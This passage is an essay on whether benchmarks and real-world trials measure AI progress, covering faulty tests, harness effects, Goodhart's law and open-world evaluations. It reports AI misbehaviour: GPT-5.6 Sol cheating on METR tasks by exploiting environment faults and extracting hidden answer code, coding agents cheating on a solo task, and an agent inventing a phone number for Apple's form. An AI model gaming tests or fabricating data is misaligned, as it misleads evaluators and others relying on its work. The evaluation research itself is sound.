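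The objection about software is harder to answer with a formula. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, written when the best systems had a software horizon of about an hour, gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on an ordinary computer. People completed about 73% of them, typically in less than two minutes, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. Those scores are old, but they show that a long horizon in one field doesn't guarantee even a short one in another. Marcus made a testable guess that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes freelance projects as well as a professional.

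### Three ways a good score can mislead

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which a system scored well but served people badly, and sorts the failures into three types.

Proxy displacement occurs when developers measure something convenient in place of what matters, without showing that the two are correlated. Some American healthcare algorithms used patients' predicted costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The biased algorithm automatically enrolled 17.7% of Black patients for extra care, while an unbiased one would have enrolled 46.5%.

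Temporal collapse means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. People who used the therapy chatbot Woebot had fewer symptoms after two or three weeks, but reviews of mental-health chatbots found only weak and inconsistent evidence of a meaningful benefit later. Distributional concealment means hiding failures in an average. For example, image classifiers for COVID-19 scored well on chest X-rays partly by learning which hospital or scanner an image came from, but failed on images from elsewhere.

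Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure utility, the change in what a person can do because of using an AI system:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here *C* is a list of measured abilities for a particular person, goal and setting. The result depends on what "before" refers to. Suppose a junior programmer fixes 10 bugs a week before getting an AI assistant. Six months later she fixes 14 a week with it, but only 8 without it. The assistant now lets her fix six more bugs a week than she could alone, but she fixes two fewer alone than she did before she had it. An employer who plans to keep the assistant may care only about the gain, while the programmer might worry about the skill she has lost.

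The collection shows how scores can mislead but not how often they do, because Mondal and Bhardwaj selected cases in which something went wrong. They count 28 cases in one place and 24 in another, and many involve older prediction software instead of generative AI. In one entry, on study notes written by AI, they infer the harm from research on memory and report no measured harm from the notes. They accept benchmarks for tracking ability when little is at stake, but reject deploying a system with serious consequences based on its scores alone.

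The healthcare example is also a problem for people who favor outcomes. Healthcare spending is a real quantity that insurers care about, not a test score, yet it was still a poor measure of who needed care. A delivered outcome is a good measure only if it is the outcome somebody wanted.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar, whose organisations carry out AI evaluations, apply the law to AI leaderboards. They give the example of Devin, a coding agent that had impressive SWE-bench results but worked unevenly in hands-on trials. They blame its failures more on unreliability than on a lack of ability. They state the law more strongly than the argument needs, saying that a measure that becomes a target stops measuring what matters. A benchmark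 can lose some of its value and still be informative.

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Developers gain from high benchmark scores.
2. Developers work harder on whatever they gain from.
3. Some of the work that raises scores does less for usefulness.
4. Nothing else makes up the difference.
5. Therefore scores rise faster than the usefulness they stand for.

The first four steps are empirical, and the evidence for them varies. The first is easy to support, since companies advertise their scores and customers compare them. To support the second, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of models' improvement to billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions and example answers aimed at the tested abilities. But developers also earn money from useful products, and some of the training tasks Patel describes, such as building financial models in Excel,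 are practice for paid work as well as tests.

The third step is the most disputed because it depends on how well models generalise. Sutskever thinks they generalise far worse than people, but his bug story and his comparison of two students are illustrations more than proof.

The fourth argument is that a model can become more useful without scoring any higher, for instance because its price falls. Nadella recalled that Microsoft sold little of its database software in India until customers could rent it through the cloud, and the market then became far bigger. Cheaper AI could spread in the same way.

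"Faster" also needs a definition, because test points and value to a client have no common unit. One practical approach is to record how useful past models were at given scores, then check whether newer, higher-scoring models are less useful than that relationship predicts. A constant shortfall would not be enough, because Goodhart's law predicts a growing one. METR's reviews of AI-written code gave only weak evidence of a growing shortfall.

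Narayanan and Kapoor would want separate measures of products and adoption even if no developer had ever trained towards a test, so their case for outcomes doesn't depend on Goodhart's law. The law also applies to outcomes once they become targets. For example, a company that rewards programmers for closing more tickets with AI may get more closed tickets without better software.

### The problem of waiting

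The main objection is that outcomes arrive late and may not reveal an ability until somebody uses it. If firms take two years to put a new model to work, this year's output mostly reflects the models of two years ago, and a sudden improvement in research would not show up in output for another two years. A model may also be able to do something harmful long before anyone tries it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a measure of impact isn't flawed just because it registers change late. If people's lives haven't changed yet, a measure that shows no change is correct. This is a good answer for an economist who wants to know how quickly AI is changing the economy, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to require safeguards before a release, because the outcome the government would wait for may be the harm it wants to prevent.

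Mondal and Bhardwaj want to measure utility both before and during deployment. They admit that following people for months costs more than running a benchmark, but argue that the harms in their cases cost far more. To save time, they propose simulated users, such as a junior programmer under deadline pressure, that could estimate long-term effects in days of computing. They take especially seriously the objection that a language model playing the user may have the same blind spots as the system under test. They would therefore first calibrate the simulations against records of real use, and would never let a simulation certify a system alone. But a simulation that is fast, repeatable and the same for every system is itself a benchmark, and developers would have the usual reasons to train their systems to do well on it.

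## The case for testing AI directly on real tasks

Researchers who distrust benchmark scores can give an AI system a real job and watch what it does, without waiting for results from companies or the economy. In May 2026 Kapoor and colleagues, 18 researchers from universities, companies, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute, argued for doing this regularly through open-world evaluations, which are long trials on untidy tasks. They want these trials to complement benchmarks, not replace them. People who favor delivered outcomes mostly complain that benchmark scores make AI look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this happens, but they think scores can also make AI look worse.

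### Why benchmarks can be wrong in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues trace the errors to four features of benchmarks. The tasks are precisely specified, a program grades the results, developers can easily optimise for the tasks, and each attempt is short and cheap.

Precise specification makes benchmark scores too high because it removes part of the work. In an ordinary job, somebody has to find out what the client wants and deal with whatever goes wrong. Benchmark designers have already settled most of this, so a model can score well without being able to do that work.

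A precisely specified task is also easy to train on, because reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. Keeping the test questions secret helps only partly, since the training tasks may closely resemble them. Training for scores can also make a model less useful. For example, a model scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions if it guesses when unsure, but a doctor who relies on it needs to know that it is unsure.

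Automatic grading can make scores too high or too low. The grading program gives full marks to work with faults it doesn't check for, and no marks to an agent that could have done the task but met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. Suppose an agent can do 90% of the tasks in a web benchmark, but CAPTCHAs block it on 30% of the sites, regardless of the task. It scores 63%. If only 10% of the sites block it the following year, its score rises 18 points to 81%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

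Small budgets make benchmark scores too low. The iPhone app trial cost about $1,000. At that price, one attempt at each of 500 tasks would cost about half a million dollars. Designers of large benchmarks therefore have to keep attempts cheap, even though some agents would do better with more time and money.

Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while Kapoor and colleagues are more interested in the best that an agent can do under favorable conditions, because that may soon become common. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

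$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A spammer trying to get an app into a store can ignore the 18 or so failures, but the average success rate is the better guide for someone who needs a tax return done correctly the first time.

These arguments show that scores can be too low as well as too high, but Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how large either error usually is. So the arguments don't justify raising or lowering a particular score without looking at how the agent got it.

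### How to run a trial

For open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues look for tasks that would take a person days or weeks, preferably on live services instead of in a sealed test environment. They apply these criteria loosely, and count the C compiler experiment even though it ran in a sealed environment.

Researchers should say in advance which ability they want to measure. The compiler experiment caused arguments partly because it was unclear which ability was being tested. The compiler passed 99% of a standard set of difficult tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. But as Kapoor and colleagues note, users complained that when they first installed it, it failed on "hello world", the simplest practice program. The experiment was good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but much weaker evidence that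 they can produce software people would want to use.

The researchers then do a dry run to find faults in the harness. During the real trial they may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed program, but they must record when, why and how they did it, because help can decide the result. In one earlier trial, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both cheated when working alone, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. Someone who heard only about the success would badly overestimate what the agent could do by itself.

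Afterwards the researchers study the logs, which record the agent's actions and reasoning. Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far more than people can read, so researchers use AI tools to search them. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn that these tools make mistakes and need evaluating too. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs so that outsiders can look for anything the researchers missed. They also suggest having a second agent watch the first during the trial, because by the time researchers read the logs, it is too late to stop a harmful action.

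Finally, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the cost. They surveyed ten earlier trials, including an AI-run shop and a web browser written by hundreds of agents. Costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was.

### An app in the App Store

The same group runs CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) and plans a new trial every one to two months, according to Princeton University. The first was the iPhone app trial, which the group published in April 2026. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness.

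The researchers asked for a simple app because many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code. They wanted to know whether an agent could also handle the bureaucracy, such as obtaining security certificates, publishing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's forms. They gave the agent a virtual Mac and the accounts it would need. They told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help.

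The agent took 45 minutes and about $25 to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. It then spent about $975 checking whether Apple had approved the app, partly because Kapoor and colleagues had set it to check every five minutes. Partway through, without prompting, it started delegating the checks to subagents (helper agents it starts itself) and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

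People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules and security measures or to a crash in OpenClaw. For example, Apple deliberately prevents software from approving a two-factor login. A benchmark would have counted such obstacles as failures of the agent unless its designers had found a way around them. The agent caused the fifth intervention by losing track of login details that the researchers had given it.

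The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number required by Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The researchers suspect they may have encouraged this by telling the agent that they would count its requests for help. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and a screenshot in the store had obvious formatting errors. App Store approval is a real-world outcome, but in this case it was a lenient check on quality.

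Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published the result. Preparing the harness had cost $50 plus staff time, and a spammer would have to do it only once before submitting thousands of apps. One success justifies that warning, but it doesn't show whether people wanted the breathing app or how the agent would have handled a rejection, since Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

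### Two research papers

A later CRUX trial tested whether agents can do AI research, which many people who forecast explosive progress assume they soon will. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that in most existing tests an agent tries to improve a fixed measure, such as how fast a small model trains. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. But researchers also have to decide which ideas to try, what evidence would settle a question, and when to abandon an approach that isn't working.

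Some developers have tested for this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, gave each question to an agent, and asked the original authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions.

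One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents, both Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing credit, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

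The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from the extension, the researchers stepped in to patch a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts, and were interested in a few minor findings. But they rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

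From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgment about what a good paper needs.** The agents accepted or dropped ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One tried a few possible signals for the alarm, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap".
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** The agents could get feedback from AI reviewers, including a subagent that never once recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
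- **Failure to start again.** The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but never went back to look for a seventh.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it.
- **Forgetting instructions.** Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

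The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human ones. This might mean models are already better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use those judgments to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

To check whether the failures came from one model or harness, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This time the harness restarted the agent if it stopped early. The first agents had spent too little, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper again contributed nothing new. However, it found and used real data that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial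 changes. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the failures, although it covered only one of the two questions and the researchers put less effort into tuning the harness.

Before the trial, twelve of the collaborators wrote down what they expected. Nearly all of them thought an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic about the engineering. Most also expected the agents to report results selectively, but the researchers found no evidence of this in the logs. The agents gave up their more impressive claims when the experiments didn't support them. Written predictions make a single trial more informative because nobody can claim afterwards to have known the result all along.

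### How much a few trials can show

The samples are tiny. An agent with a 5% success rate would succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard, the app trial rules out only success rates below about 5%. By the same standard, two rejected papers rule out only success rates above about 78%. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30%. If that had been right for each paper, both would have failed about half the time.

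Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting results over many attempts where researchers can afford it. They also reply that close study reveals things a success rate can't. That reply works well for the research trial, because neither paper came close to succeeding and Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures in two earlier pilot runs. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence of how these agents fail at research, but poor evidence of how often they fail.

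The rate of progress is harder to measure with such trials. Opus 4.6 succeeded at publishing a simple app, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed at writing a NeurIPS paper because that task is harder. Repeating the same task each year wouldn't fully solve this, because an agent with internet access can find more help every year, and could even find the published logs of earlier attempts. Kapoor and colleagues concede that results a year apart aren't comparable. Shadow evaluations avoid leaked answers by using new unpublished papers, but each paper addresses a different question, which may be easier or harder than the last. Researchers could test several generations of models on the same question only while the paper stayed unpublished.

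For judging speed, the trials are more useful as a check on benchmark trends than as a trend of their own. A success also shows that AI had an ability by a certain date. A failure is less conclusive, because the same model might have succeeded with a better harness. Two thirds of the collaborators said in advance that a run might fail because of the harness.

The choice of task can also decide the conclusion. Someone who wanted to show that agents are nearly ready to replace people could keep choosing simple apps, and a sceptic could keep choosing research that needs original ideas. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to more routine research, and that AI companies might not need this kind of originality to speed up their work if improving fixed measures is enough. In that case, AI research could accelerate even if the agents failed every shadow evaluation.

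The researchers' own views may also have influenced the result. Kirgis and colleagues, who designed the trial and interpreted the logs, disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

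Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave the agents generous budgets and changed the instructions after the pilot runs to prevent known mistakes. They also invited collaborators who disagreed with them, some of whom still blame the failures on faulty reasoning, while the core team blames a lack of creativity. They don't believe anyone can run such a trial without bias, and want teams with different expectations to run their own. They have published the reviews so that others can judge the work. But the alarm paper was still unpublished in August 2026, so they withheld the agent's version of it and the detailed logs, which means outsiders can fully check only the personality project for now.

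The trial also didn't include the strongest model available, Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had limited its ability to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it properly. They plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5, and are seeking access to a version of Fable without the limits.

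## Whether published scores measure the ability they name

Most estimates of the speed of AI progress depend on benchmark scores because there are still too few long trials on real tasks. A score can be wrong even about the ability its test is meant to measure, which is a more basic problem than the common complaint that test tasks are unlike real work. For example, a coding test can fail correct code, or a model can pass by remembering the answer. Researchers have measured several of these errors, and some are as large as the gains people want to measure.

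### Faulty tests and remembered answers

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That is 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty.

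Most of the faulty tests required something the task description left out. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. For example, the tests for a task involving Pylint, a code-checking tool, tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer had made up that name, so a correct repair that didn't use it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. A SymPy task described only one of the three problems that the original change had fixed, but its tests checked for all three.

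These faults lower scores, but memorized answers raise them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included information from Django's release notes about roughly when the parameter was added. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. This shows that they had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores.

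The top reported score suggests that models can pass some of the 82 faulty tasks. A model that failed all of them could score no higher than about 84%, but a co-creator of SWE-bench, commenting on kmdupree's post *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, put the top score at 93.9%. A model with that score on all 500 tasks must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the answers, guessed from the surrounding code what the tests required, or been better than the reviewers thought possible.

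The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can inflate rival models' scores. However, OpenAI also reported the problem in its own model, and five months later it rejected the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

That replacement was SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so more may be broken.

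Some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro raise scores because their tests check too little and pass incomplete repairs. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so by that count at least 105 of them were faulty.

People who write mathematics problems can get the answers wrong, even though each problem has only one right answer. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the ranking of models stayed broadly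 similar after the correction but scores rose, which means the errors had made AI look worse at mathematics than it was.

### The software around the model

Even when the questions are sound, a score depends on the harness. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The best published score on that benchmark had risen by only six points in the half-year before OpenAI's audit, so someone comparing two models in different harnesses could easily mistake the effect of the harness for more than six months of progress.

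An open model's score also depends on which company hosts it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from around 80% with some hosts to below 40% with others. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests. Epoch counted these failures as wrong answers for this comparison, though it normally resolves them before publishing a score.

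Changing the harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3 than on SWE-bench Verified. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

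The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this makes little difference. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable measurements, as long as their scores aren't mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the gain on the Standard harness alone was 55.

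Sol's low score was partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own later tests of Astra were consistent with it. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. People can solve every game, but the score depends on how few actions they need, so 48% doesn't mean failing half the games.

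### Deciding what counts as a success

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It depends on a rule for marking each attempt. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

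| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding them would be fair if Sol had cheated on a typical selection of tasks, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long ones. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

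Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. A horizon of 270 hours would mean more than four doublings since then. The same attempts by the same model are therefore compatible with either no progress in about five months or progress at several times the usual speed.

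METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to judge the risk from one model, but it doesn't help measure the speed of progress, because an estimate that people accept for fitting the trend can't also be evidence for the trend.

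### When a test has the wrong name

A well-run benchmark can still measure something other than the ability in its title. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

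Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because scores on small benchmarks are noisy. When Epoch ran one model on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A company could announce a gain of that size even if its model had not improved.

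The review covers papers up to 2024 and gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one. Reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review is better evidence about how researchers design benchmarks than about any particular score in a 2026 product launch.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If benchmarks measure the abilities they name, two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and a test of something else should rank them differently. Some benchmarks behaved as expected; for example, models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of answering harmless ones. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks,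 a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. A company whose models got better at reasoning could therefore report less bias without having reduced it. SWE-bench Verified also measures less than "software engineering" implies, since METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass its tests.

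Two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Likewise, newer models may know more and reason better even if knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for general ability. If general ability explains the similar rankings, a "reasoning" score could be a decent guide to how fast models are improving overall, even if it is badly named. But it would be poor evidence that reasoning in particular had improved.

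### How few testers there are

Comparing results from independent testers would expose many of these errors, but a large share of the evidence may come from one source. In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa describes the collection as an audit sample, not a census.

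The 73.2% figure probably overstates how much the field as a whole depends on METR. Costa chose many of the systems for a planned comparison between computing power and METR's horizons, so METR was bound to feature heavily. The collection also includes both 50% and 80% horizons for 26 models, which would account for all 52 METR results. Both horizons for a model come from the same fitted curve, and counting each model once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%. Most of the results would still share the same tasks, human times and fitting method, so a mistake in any of these could affect them all.

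Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks in its combined index, including SWE-bench Verified and both the old and the corrected FrontierMath. Errors in these benchmarks still affect the index, but much less than they affect the benchmarks' own scores.

### Effects on the level and the rate

An error that makes the level of a score wrong doesn't always make the rate of progress wrong. Suppose that a share *f* of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, and that a model passes a fraction *A* of the sound tasks and a fraction *G* of the faulty ones. Its score is

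$$S = (1-f)A + fG$$

Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty (*f* = 30%), close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, and that in one year the best model goes from passing 20% of the sound tasks to passing 60%. If no model can pass the faulty tasks, the score rises from 14% to 42%. Both scores are too low, and the gain is 28 points instead of 40, but the score still triples, as it should. If the newer model also passes half of the faulty tasks because it remembers the answers, its score is 57%. The gain is then 43 points, and the score roughly quadruples.

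Faulty tasks can hide progress or exaggerate it, depending on whether newer models pass more of them. They distort scores most near the top of the scale. If 30% of the tasks are faulty and no model can pass them, scores cannot rise above 70%, and progress appears to stall there even if models keep improving.

Contamination raises scores, and it exaggerates the rate of progress if newer models were trained on more of the answers than older ones. This is likely for a public benchmark, because people keep discussing and copying its answers online, where developers collect training data.

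Using the same harness for every model can still distort the measured rate of progress. Epoch found that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models. A poor harness may therefore lower the scores of old models more than those of new ones, making progress look faster than it was. It could also make progress look slower if the new models depend on features the harness doesn't support.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. If newer models cheat more often, this rule will make progress look too slow, while counting cheating as success would make it look too fast.

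Changing the tasks can change the measured rate of progress. Costa compared seven models on METR's old and new task sets and found that one doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. When METR switched to the new tasks, its doubling time for models since 2024 dropped, and this difference could explain nearly all of that drop.

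### Hidden questions, independent runs and audit trails

Keeping questions secret is the obvious protection against contamination. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that governments and charities fund continuous testing outside the AI companies, with secret questions and regular replacements. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked it.)

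But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outsiders had little chance of spotting the errors. The secrecy is also uneven, since OpenAI helped to fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Independent runs can prevent each developer from choosing the harness that gives its own model the best score. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, describes how the organisation tests all models in the same set-up. Outside testers can also catch faults in a developer's test environment. The Decoder reports that a small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because it copied the repairs from later versions of the code, which had accidentally been included in its environment. However, if the benchmark's questions are faulty, an independent run will have the same faults.

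Outside testers aren't always fully independent either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of manual reviews, any requirements hidden in the tests, precautions against leaks, the remaining uncertainty and a separate score for the cleaner tasks. OpenAI's two audits don't meet this standard because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Other people therefore can't use the audits to recalculate scores without the broken tasks.

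Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the benchmark.

Benchmark maintainers can publish an audit trail without revealing secret questions. Epoch AI published the number of FrontierMath problems it had changed and retested a selection of notable models on the corrected set. It also retested key models after upgrading its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, and now shows only scores from the new version by default. Retesting is especially useful for measuring the speed of progress, because old and new models are then scored on the same test. Researchers can also use it to work out how an old scale relates to a new one, but they usually have too few models. Costa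 estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale between METR's two task sets would take about 31 models tested on both, and only seven were available.

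## Whether work that passes a test is work a client would accept

Even a test without mistakes covers only what its designers thought to check. Code can pass but be so untidy that the project's maintainers refuse it, and a video can play correctly but look amateurish. Researchers have therefore asked maintainers and trained reviewers to judge AI's work as they would judge a person's, and have found a large difference between how much work passes and how much people would accept. Whether that difference is growing matters more for judging the speed of progress, but it is harder to tell.

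### Code that passed, reviewed by maintainers

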